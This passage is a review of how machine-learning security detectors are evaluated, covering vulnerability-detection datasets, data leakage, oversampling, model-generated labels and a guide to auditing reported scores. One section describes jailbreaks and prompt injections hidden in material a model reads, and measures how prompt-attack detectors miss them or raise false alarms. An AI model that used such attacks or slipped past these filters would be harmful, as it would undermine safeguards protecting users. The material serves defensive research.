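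Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether such detectors also work on real software. They sorted the available data by how real the code and the labels are. In Juliet and SARD, both are synthetic. The Draper dataset has real functions, but its labels come from rule-based tools, so a detector trained on it inherits those tools' false alarms. The most realistic data comes from real flaws that developers found and fixed.

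The example programs are much simpler than real flaws. In one, a ten-line function moves a pointer through a text and then frees the memory from the wrong starting point. A real flaw in a Linux networking program is harder to see. Before copying a host name into a fixed-size buffer, the program checks whether the name is too long, but the check compares the wrong quantities and can never be true, so an overlong name overflows the buffer. The developers fixed it by changing one condition.

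Chakraborty and colleagues collected 18,169 functions from the Chromium browser and the Debian version of Linux, 9.2% of them vulnerable. They measured the F1 scores of four published detectors on these functions, first as originally trained and then after retraining on part of the new data.

| Detector | Original training data | Published | On Chromium and Debian | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
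| VulDeePecker | SARD and NVD | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| SySeVR | SARD and NVD | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% |
| Russell et al. | Juliet | 84.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Devign | Two real projects | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |

Flagging every function would give an F1 of 16.8% on this dataset. None of the detectors in the table beat that before retraining, and two still scored below it afterwards. A version of Russell et al.'s detector trained on the Draper data scored 23.7% before retraining. Across this dataset and a second real one, F1 fell by an average of 73% without retraining and 54% with it.

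The change in the proportion of vulnerable code explains only part of the fall in F1. VulDeePecker's published scores imply a recall of about 84% and a false-positive rate of about 6% on data in which 31% of the examples were vulnerable. At the same rates, its F1 on the new data would be about 70%, not 12%.

Duplicates had also raised the published scores. VulDeePecker replaces names in the code with placeholders and keeps only the lines around risky operations, which makes many different snippets identical. After this step, 67% of its original data were duplicates, compared with 26% of the Chromium and Debian data. Chakraborty and colleagues also checked which parts of the code the detectors relied on. In one function that a detector correctly flagged, the most influential lines were unrelated to the flaw.

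They then built their own detector, ReVeal, which turns each function into a list of numbers and balances the training data with SMOTE. SMOTE creates new examples by blending existing ones, which works on lists of numbers but would produce nonsense if applied to lines of code. Balancing with these synthetic examples raised F1 on both datasets of real code. However, F1 depends on the decision threshold, and the gain may come from shifting it.

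ReVeal reached an F1 of 41.3% on the Chromium and Debian data, the best of the detectors tested. Its recall was 61% and its precision 31%, which implies that it flagged about 14% of the functions that were not vulnerable. On the second dataset, where 45% of the functions are vulnerable, its F1 was 64.4%, compared with 62.1% for flagging every function.

### A simple model on the same examples

Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker's data in one of their four case studies. They took the 39,757 snippets that concern memory buffers, 26% of them vulnerable, and read a random sample by hand. Some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. An array of 32 characters, for example, appeared 116 times, 115 of them in snippets without a flaw.

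The sizes themselves can explain little of VulDeePecker's score, because the most lopsided ones are rare and the detector replaces numbers with placeholders such as INT1 before it reads the code. But Arp and colleagues found that these placeholders, along with brackets and commas, were among the tokens that most influenced its decisions, and concluded that the detector combines artefacts of the dataset.

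They also trained a support vector machine on runs of three consecutive tokens. Such a model adds up evidence from short fragments and can't follow data through a program.

| Model | Parameters | Flaws found at 2.9% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1.2 million | 81.8% |
| Support vector machine | 66,000 | 96.3% |

The simple model's higher recall suggests that the task needs little understanding of the code. It does not prove that the model uses artefacts, because a short fragment, such as a call to a function that copies text without checking its length, can be a real warning sign. A stronger reason for doubt is that VulDeePecker cuts each snippet to 50 tokens and hides the numbers, which makes it impossible in some snippets to tell whether the data fit into the buffer.

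### Functions mined from fixes

Later datasets contain real functions from public projects, labelled automatically. BigVul, a popular one, is built from commits (saved sets of changes) that fix a known vulnerability. It labels the old version of every function changed in these commits as vulnerable. But developers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same commit, so many of these functions were never vulnerable.

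In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked whether functions labelled vulnerable really were. Three of them judged 50 random functions with that label from each of several datasets and decided by majority vote. They took the figures for other datasets, including BigVul, from an earlier study that used the same method.

| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that are correct | Vulnerable test functions that also appear in training data |
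|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE (Devign's data) | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul, their own dataset | 86% or 92%, depending on the rule | 0% |

With 50 functions per sample, the 92% has a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. PrimeVul combines four earlier datasets and changes them in several ways:

- A function counts as vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function, or if the NVD's description of the flaw points to it.
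- Functions that differ only in spacing count as duplicates and appear once.
- The oldest 80% of commits form the training set and the newest 10% the test set, and functions from one commit stay together.
- Only 2.7% of the test functions are vulnerable.

Ding and colleagues trained five language models for code on BigVul and on PrimeVul. The first three result columns show F1, and the last shows the share of flaws that the PrimeVul-trained models missed when the threshold allowed at most 0.5% false positives.

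| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% | 89.9% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% | 88.8% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 89.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% | 89.6% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% | 91.5% |

None of this was visible in accuracy, which was about 97% for every model on PrimeVul, while a detector that flags nothing would reach 97.3%. At the stricter threshold, StarCoder2 found about 72 of the 695 flaws and raised up to 126 false alarms.

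PrimeVul changed the labels, duplicates, chronological order and class balance all at once, so the table does not show how much each contributed to the drop. To measure the effect of duplicates, Evertz and colleagues in *Chasing Shadows* trained a code model on three vulnerability datasets and deliberately added part of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 8 to 11 points, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the leak. At that rate, the 12.7% of copies in BigVul would account for roughly 5 to 7 points of a drop of more than 40. Wrong labels may matter more, because a model can score well on BigVul by learning which functions developers tend to change during a fix, which is easier than finding the flaw.

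Ding and colleagues also tested the models on 564 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The versions share at least 80% of their text, so a model can't rely on style or topic to tell them apart. StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and called both benign in 88.3%. Raising the weight of vulnerable functions in training left the share of missed flaws near 90%, as expected if class weights mainly move the threshold for flagging a function. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the pairs, even when asked to reason step by step.

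### Flaws written by language models

Researchers now also ask language models to write vulnerable code, especially for rare kinds of flaw. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, report the largest gain from this. Their generator assigns four roles to language models:

1. One invents an application and a way to attack it.
2. Another writes code with the flaw, and its comments describe only what the code is meant to do.
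3. A third finds the flaw and writes a repaired version, with comments that explain the original flaw and the fix.
4. The last compares the two versions and checks that the flaw is present in one and gone from the other.

Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder on different datasets and tested it on BenchVul, a benchmark with 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each of 25 kinds of flaw, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

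| Training data | Accuracy on held-out data from the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| TitanVul, their cleaned collection of real functions | 58.4% | 76.7% |
| TitanVul plus generated flaws | – | 87.4% |

The 10.7-point gain from generated flaws was measured partly on generated code, because Li and colleagues used the same generator to fill out BenchVul where real examples were too few. They ensured that no function appeared in both the training data and BenchVul, but the generated functions in each could still share a style. If the explanatory comments stayed in the code, for example, a detector could recognise a repaired function by its comments alone.

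Synthetic examples could account for the entire gain in detecting passwords written directly into code. Accuracy on this flaw rose from 60% to 83%. The combined real data contained only 21 examples of the flaw, so at least 29 of the 50 in BenchVul are synthetic. If the detector improved from 60% to 100% on the synthetic functions and did not improve on the real ones, accuracy would also rise by 23 points. Scoring the real functions separately would show how much the detector improved on them.

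The evidence for cleaning the data is stronger than the evidence for generating more. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder on all the public datasets combined, removing duplicates but skipping the further cleaning. The model scored 64.7% on BenchVul, 12 points lower than when trained on TitanVul. Here too the comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own data, because language models filtered both TitanVul and BenchVul for functions that make sense on their own.

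Other researchers insert flaws into existing programs instead of generating whole functions. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which builds a benchmark this way, warns that the insertion may leave traces such as a sudden change of style. It also notes that the benchmark can underrate a detector, because it treats the original code as sound and counts the detection of any flaw already in it as a false alarm.

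Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find weak results on real code. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) concludes that deep-learning detectors are not robust enough for use, and that language models are inconsistent at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) summarises a study of JavaScript in which language models missed over 75% of real flaws when the researchers strictly limited false positives. These studies test how well a model labels code it is given, not how well newer models find flaws when they can search a whole program and run it.

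### Training data and labels that models produce

Evertz and colleagues also tested what can happen when models learn from text that other models generated, as in ten of the papers they reviewed. They trained a small code model on 50,000 Python samples, used it to generate a new set of the same size, trained the next model on that set, and repeated this for ten generations. The original model's perplexity, which is higher the worse it predicts a text, rose with each generation of code, and the differences between samples grew.

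This is an extreme case, because each generation learned only from the output of the one before, whereas most researchers add generated examples to real ones, and do so only once. The experiment also did not test whether a vulnerability detector gets worse.

Labels from language models are a more immediate concern because a wrong label in the test set directly distorts the score. Evertz and colleagues found that eight papers used such labels without checking them, six did so in part, and one probably did. Nine of these 15 papers discussed the problem.

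The version of the labelling model also affects the labels. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for finding hateful posts with different versions of GPT-4, using posts that already had labels. One version found 82% of the hateful posts and another 41%. If a researcher used the second version to label a test set, more than half of the hateful posts would be labelled harmless, and a detector that correctly flagged them would appear to raise false alarms. If a paper names only "GPT-4", readers cannot tell which version produced the labels.

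### Malicious prompts from another source

Companies increasingly place a detector in front of a language model to block malicious prompts. These include jailbreaks, which are meant to get the model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes, such as an e-mail it has to summarise. Developers usually train these detectors on a mixture of public datasets, some of them synthetic.

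Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Six contain only attacks and five only benign prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin then trained detectors on the internal signals of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their ROC-AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. With three other language models, the gap between the two tests was 8 to 16.5 points.

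The false-alarm rates on the held-out benign sources, at a threshold of 0.5, vary widely:

| Held-out source | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|
| E-mails from the company Enron | 17.4% |
| 10k_prompts | 7.6% |
| softAge | 4.9% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| All five | 6.8% |

The detector flagged only about 0.8% of the Enron e-mails when other Enron e-mails were in its training data. It looked for attacks on language models, not phishing, but the result shows how a new source of ordinary mail can cause false alarms. The detector also found 67% of the indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in material a language model reads. If one e-mail in 1,000 contained such an attack and the other mail resembled Enron's, about 0.4% of the alarms would be real.

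Recognising which dataset an example came from may not fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points even on a group of datasets that contain both classes. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the result, because other features carried the same information. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including class balancing and reweighting, and the best gained 0.7 points.

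ProtectAI's released detector flagged 4.2% of the benign prompts in the collection but found only 8% of the indirect injections. On the same collection, Deepset's released detector found 99.8% of the attacks but flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes that each standard dataset covers a different part of the problem, such as direct attacks, attacks hidden in documents or harmless prompts with suspicious words. It therefore uses one threshold for all of them, as an operator would have to.

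Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary held-out data but flagged about a third of the benign prompts on security topics from public collections. They tried every threshold for three detectors, training the two neural ones five times each. None reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. Even at the best settings, the detectors flagged between 23% and 28%. These prompts are deliberately hard, so the rates do not estimate false alarms in everyday use.

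Shire and Kim also trained on harmless prompts that look like attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts they had put together for the same purpose, but most remained on prompts from public collections, even when the researchers added more examples. They did not try training on examples that match the public prompts, which might work better. Model-written test prompts can hide such a failure. NotInject, a popular test for false alarms, consists of harmless prompts that a model wrote around typical attack words, and its makers acknowledge that it may understate false alarms on realistic prompts.

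## How to audit a reported score and run a sound evaluation

An outside auditor can look for signs of many of the faults described so far, and can check more if the researchers released their data and code as well as a paper. Each check misses some faults, so a score that passes one check may still be wrong.

### With only the paper

An auditor can begin by comparing the reported score with those of two useless detectors, one that never raises an alarm and one that flags everything. The auditor can calculate both of these scores from π, the share of attacks in the test set, without the data itself.

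| Useless detector and score | Formula | π = 50% | π = 5% | π = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm: accuracy | 1 − π | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Never raises an alarm: weighted F1 | 2(1 − π)² / (2 − π) | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
| Flags everything: F1 on attacks | 2π / (1 + π) | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

Comparing a score with both baselines catches scores that come mostly from the class mix. It misses leakage, because a detector that has memorised its test records easily beats both.

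The published numbers can also reveal the class mix of the test set. Let specificity be the share of benign records that the detector leaves alone. Accuracy is then the average of recall and specificity, weighted by class size:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

Solving for π gives

π = (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity)

Suppose a dataset contains 5% attacks, and a paper reports a recall of 0.98, a specificity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.95. The formula gives an attack share of π = 50%, so the test set was balanced. At the original 5% share, accuracy would have been 0.923. The formula is unreliable when recall and specificity are almost equal, because rounding errors dominate the result.

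Small test sets allow a stricter check, since only a few scores are possible. If a test set contains 13 attacks, recall can be 11/13 = 0.85 or 12/13 = 0.92, but never 0.90. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) automates such tests. It takes the reported scores, their rounding, and a description of the test set or cross-validation. For a single test set, it supports 20 scores.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* explains that these tests involve no statistical inference, so any inconsistency they find is certain. They don't show what caused it. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes a similar tool, DConfusion, which found contradictions in published confusion matrices that the original researchers traced to a typing error. Consistent scores don't prove that an experiment was sound,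 because an experiment with data leakage can still produce them.

Many papers publish too little information for readers to audit their scores. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) tried to recover recall and false-positive rates from published intrusion-detection results. Five articles yielded 24 results, 19 of them with a complete confusion matrix. But ten of those 19 described performance on training data, so they don't show how well the models detect intrusions in new traffic. Other articles gave only an F1 score or did not state how many records each class had.

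### With the data

To check whether the pattern of missing values predicts the label, an auditor marks each value as present or missing and trains a detector on these marks alone, using the original split. If the ROC-AUC is well above 0.5, the auditor has to find out why.

This test fails if the researchers have already filled the gaps, but simple filling methods leave repeated values. A column of measurements that contains 43.7182 thousands of times was probably filled with an average. If it contains two such repeated values, each in only one class, the researchers probably used class averages, which leak the label. Regression filling gives a different value for every gap, so looking for repeated values won't detect it.

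Exact duplicates across the training and test sets are easy to find. The auditor counts the test records that also occur in the training set and scores the detector separately on the rest. If 800 of 1,000 test attacks have a copy in the training set, and the detector finds 99% of these but only 60% of the other 200, the reported recall is 91%, but 60% is the better estimate for new attacks. This search misses near-copies from the same campaign. To account for them, the auditor has to split the data again with related flows on the same side, retrain the detector and compare the scores.

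*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) made this comparison on traffic from connected devices. It tested a random split of the flows against a split that kept each capture file, the recording of one session, entirely in either the training set or the test set. The detector was LightGBM, a boosting method similar to XGBoost. The table shows averages over three runs for three of the four feature sets.

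| Feature set | Recall, files kept whole | Recall, random split | Macro F1, files kept whole | Macro F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 80.6% | 93.5% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Behavioural features | 89.3% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| Features with timestamps | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

An auditor who compared only F1 would have missed the inflated recall. With the behavioural features, the published scores imply that the random split also raised the false-positive rate from about 3% to about 9%, which offset the effect of the higher recall on F1. In the last row, both splits give almost perfect scores, probably because the timestamps reveal which recordings contain attacks. Keeping files whole does not remove that shortcut, but training a detector on one suspicious column at a time would expose it.

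For SMOTE, the auditor can count the synthetic training points that have a parent in the test set. Any count above zero shows that the researchers balanced the data before the split. The simplest way to get the count is to rerun the code and record the parents of each synthetic point.

Without the code, an auditor can try to separate real from synthetic records in a table expanded with SMOTE by using a method from Ganev and colleagues (2026), which Intharah and colleagues describe. SMOTE places each synthetic record on a line between two real ones, so the method treats the middle one of three records on a line as synthetic. This assumes that no three real records lie on a line, which is doubtful for network data because flows from one campaign that differ only in duration all lie on the same line. Rounding the synthetic values also moves them off the lines. The method finds nothing if the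 records came from a generative model, which doesn't interpolate between pairs of real records.

### Do the synthetic attacks look like attacks?

Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, proposed a check on the synthetic records themselves. In security terms, it works like this:

1. Hide a random part of the benign records.
2. Oversample the attacks, using only the remaining data.
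3. Put the hidden records back.
4. Find the original record most similar to each synthetic attack.

The error rate is the share of synthetic attacks whose most similar record is benign. The study tested 72 oversampling methods on three small biological datasets, each with 35 to 51 rare examples and more than 1,400 common ones. It hid 10% of the common examples and averaged the results of five runs.

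| Method | Yeast4 | Yeast5 | Yeast6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 37% | 9% | 23% |
| Borderline-SMOTE, first version | 22% | 22% | 31% |
| ADASYN | 46% | 17% | 42% |
| DSMOTE, the best of the 72 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

DSMOTE's error rate rose to 64% on a fourth dataset when 25% of the common-class examples were hidden. Hassanat and colleagues conclude that the synthetic examples most likely belong to the common class, and they advise against oversampling in security and other sensitive fields.

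The reported results do not support such a broad conclusion. On average, 77% of SMOTE's points were most similar to a rare example, and only about a dozen of the 72 methods had an average error rate above one half. The error rate also counts similarity to any common record, including records the method had seen, so it mostly measures how much the classes overlap.

An auditor also needs to measure the error rate for held-out real attacks. If 30% of them are most similar to a benign record, an error rate of 37% for synthetic attacks is not alarming. For a fair comparison, the auditor should ignore each synthetic attack's parents, which are often its most similar records. The comparison still would not measure how much the misplaced points affect detection. Intharah and colleagues found that only 6 of 71 studies of resampling methods examined the resampled data directly.

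### With the code

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a tool that looks for leakage in notebooks, the interactive documents in which many researchers write their analysis code. The tool doesn't run the code. It traces how each table moves through the program and sorts the operations into three kinds: those that treat each row separately, those that combine rows, such as calculating a mean, and those that create new rows from old ones, such as SMOTE. It then reports three forms of leakage:

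- Preprocessing leakage: the training data contain results calculated partly from test rows.
- Overlap leakage: training and test data share rows, or contain rows made from the same originals.
- Multi-test leakage: the researchers evaluated on the same data repeatedly and kept no untouched test set.

The researchers checked 100 random notebooks by hand, and the tool could analyse 94 of them. With three possible leaks per notebook, that makes 282 decisions. The tool found 40 of the 59 real leaks and raised one false alarm, so its recall was 67.8%, its precision 97.6% and its accuracy 92.9%. A tool that never reported a leak would have been 79% accurate.

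Yang and colleagues then ran the tool on 107,603 public notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. They cover every subject, not only security.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular ones | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
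| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

The true share is probably higher, since the researchers found leakage in 40 of the 100 notebooks they checked by hand. But in the notebooks they tried out, fixing the leak often changed the accuracy only marginally. In an extreme case they show, with 200 random records and 10,000 random features, choosing the 25 best features before the split gives an accuracy of 0.76, although no model can do better than 0.5 on new data.

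The tool cannot detect when flows from one campaign appear on both sides of the split, or when training data are newer than test data, because both checks depend on what the rows mean. It would probably also miss undersampling done before the split, since it classes removing rows as harmless.

Some faults are easier for a person to find. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audited the code of detectors that analyse how programs, files and connections on a computer affect one another. MAGIC took its threshold from the precision-recall curve of the test set. Orthrus's program scored every saved stage of training on the test set and reported the best. On the THEIA dataset, this gave an average ADP (a summary of how precisely a detector finds attacks) of 0.37 over five runs, while the final stage of training scored 0.10. The intervals were wide (0.14 to 0.55 and 0.02 to 0.22), so the size of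 the inflation is uncertain.

### An invented evaluation from start to finish

This example and its results are invented. A company records its network traffic for ten weeks to find out how well a random forest would detect attacks in later weeks. It keeps every attack flow but, to save space, only one benign flow in ten, chosen at random. The resulting table has 100,000 flows, of which 200 are attack flows from 12 campaigns. The network carried 998,000 benign flows, or 4,990 for each attack flow.

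The analysts split the data first. They group the attack flows into campaigns by source, tool and time, then divide the weeks so that no campaign crosses a boundary.

| Set | Weeks | Benign flows | Password guessing | Port scans | Data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–5 | 49,900 | 50 flows, 2 campaigns | 30 flows, 2 campaigns | 10 flows, 1 campaign |
| Validation | 6–7 | 19,960 | 20 flows, 1 campaign | 15 flows, 1 campaign | 5 flows, 1 campaign |
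| Test | 8–10 | 29,940 | 50 flows, 2 campaigns | 15 flows, 1 campaign | 5 flows, 1 campaign |

A colleague who is not building the detector keeps the test set. Yang et al. recommend this for companies that buy a model from an outside team, because the team cannot tune the model on data it does not have.

The server's response time is missing in 3% of the flows. The analysts fill the gaps in all three sets with the median from the training flows, 37 milliseconds, and add a column that marks the filled values. They keep incomplete flows in the test set because the detector will encounter them in use. A detector trained only on the pattern of gaps has a ROC-AUC of 0.53 on the validation set, so the gaps alone are barely predictive of the label.

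They then try three ways of handling the imbalance, changing only the training set. PR-AUC on the validation set is 0.58 without balancing, 0.60 with class weights that count each attack about 278 times, and 0.59 with SMOTE. The validation set has only three campaigns, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The analysts choose no balancing, which also avoids distorting the predicted probabilities.

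The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company's staff can investigate, which is about 14 a day. The network carries about 14,260 benign flows a day, so the false-positive rate should be about 0.1%, or 20 of the 19,960 benign validation flows. The analysts sort these flows by score and set the threshold so that exactly 20 exceed it. This step uses no attacks, so it would work even if the validation weeks contained none.

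Only now does the colleague run the finished detector on the test set, once.

| Attack | Flows flagged | Recall | Campaigns with at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 47 of 50 | 94% | 2 of 2 |
| Port scans | 12 of 15 | 80% | 1 of 1 |
| Data theft | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| All | 59 of 70 | 84% | 3 of 4 |

The detector also flags 36 benign flows, or 0.12%, slightly more than planned. Benign traffic changes over time, and *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* measured a larger drift on real data.

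Accuracy is 99.84%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.77%. Precision on the test set is 62%, and F1 is 0.72. To estimate precision on the company's network, the analysts divide recall by the false-positive rate, which gives about 701, and then divide that by 4,990, the number of benign flows per attack flow on that network. The result is 0.14 correct alarms for every false one, or 12% precision. The staff would face about 17 false alarms a day.

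The average recall of 84% doesn't show that the detector missed the data theft, the most serious failure. If the analysts lower the threshold until the detector catches it, the test set has become a validation set, and they need new campaigns to test the detector at the new threshold.

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* gives a working example on real traffic, with five public notebooks that cover the steps from collecting packets to evaluating a model. Its main subject is recognising applications rather than attacks.

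### The cost of having few campaigns

If the 70 attack flows in the example were independent, the 95% interval for recall would run from 74% to 91%. But the number of campaigns matters more than the number of flows. The detector noticed three of four campaigns, which gives an interval so wide that it is almost useless:

| Campaigns noticed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
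| 9 of 12 | 75% | 43% to 95% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 59% to 87% |

The company could test on all 12 campaigns by holding out each one in turn, as Campos did, but the detector would then sometimes train on attacks that happened after the one it is tested on. Results for each type of attack would also remain imprecise. Even if the detector caught all three data thefts, the confidence interval for its detection rate on them would extend down to 29%.

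Precision is uncertain too. With 36 false alarms, the false-positive rate could be between 0.08% and 0.17%, so precision could be between 9% and 17%. The real uncertainty is larger because one unusual program can cause many false alarms.

Public datasets make the problem worse. Campos counts five of the eight attack classes in CIC-IDS2017 that each contain only one campaign. He also had to give up using versions of several datasets that other researchers had converted to a common set of features, because each conversion put all flows into one file without time boundaries. He advises against weakening an evaluation to suit such data and says a dataset without time boundaries may be unsuitable for rigorous tests.

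Researchers can sometimes split data by day or capture file instead of by campaign identifier, but the dataset often leaves little choice about how to split it. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a dataset with only one day of attacks before the test period. That day had to serve as validation data, so the detector was trained on the day after it. Another dataset, ATLASv2, has no validation set because its attacks fall within two consecutive days and resemble one another.

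### Published checklists

Several groups have turned such advice into lists. Intharah and colleagues propose fifteen items for studies that introduce or compare variants of SMOTE, with three on the method, four on the data, five on the experiment and three on the report. Arp and colleagues give recommendations for each of their ten pitfalls. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a reporting guideline for medical prediction models that use machine learning. According to Intharah and colleagues, its item 13 says that researchers who used methods against class imbalance should state why and how they did so and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

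| Step | Fifteen items for SMOTE studies | Ten pitfalls in security | TRIPOD+AI, item 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit every step on training data only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compare with class weights or a moved threshold | Yes | Asks for simple baselines in general | No |
| Keep the time order | No | Yes | No |
| Consider the base rate in use | No | Yes | No |
| Calibration | Yes, if the study uses probabilities | No | Asks about recalibration |

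The lists can conflict. The SMOTE checklist recommends repeated stratified cross-validation, which suits independent records. On network flows, it would split campaigns between the training and test sets, which Campos advises against. Neither the SMOTE checklist nor the ten pitfalls has a separate entry for missing values.

*Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024) offers a checklist for developers and reviewers of security models. The article follows the steps from data collection to evaluation and draws most of its examples from malware. It traces many faults to researchers who treat security data as a fixed collection, when it arrives as a stream that changes over time.

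*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) is broader in scope and gives a protocol and a reporting checklist for each of eleven kinds of security research. Le notes that the article, itself a literature review, does not include the full search record that its own protocol for literature reviews requires.

### Do checklists change practice?

The evidence is thin and indirect, because none of these works compares studies that used a checklist with studies that did not. In Arp and colleagues' survey, 46 of the 49 researchers who replied had read the paper on pitfalls, and 48 agreed that it raises awareness. The survey recorded the opinions of people who chose to answer, not what they did in their next study.

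Intharah and colleagues compared 71 studies of resampling methods from different periods. Some practices spread and others did not:

| Practice | Before 2010 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No test of statistical significance | 64% | 17% |
| Settings chosen by looking at evaluation data | 36% | 54% |
| Minimum standards met by the median study, out of seven | 3 | 4 |

One proposed explanation is that evaluation practices spread when software makes them easy and reviewers expect them. A 2006 guide gave a complete recipe for significance tests, and a popular program, KEEL, then built them in. By contrast, fewer than one study in ten uses PR-AUC, although a paper with more than 5,000 citations recommends it for unbalanced data. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because each period contains only 13 to 24 studies and many other things changed over the same years.

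Software does not guarantee good practice either. Programming libraries offer pipelines, which bundle the preparation steps with the model and fit both only on training data. Yang and colleagues found pipelines in 5.5% of the notebooks, and 18.1% of those still had preprocessing leakage, compared with 12.3% of all notebooks. People who use pipelines probably do more data preparation, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. In the samples the researchers inspected, some preparation steps were often outside the pipeline.
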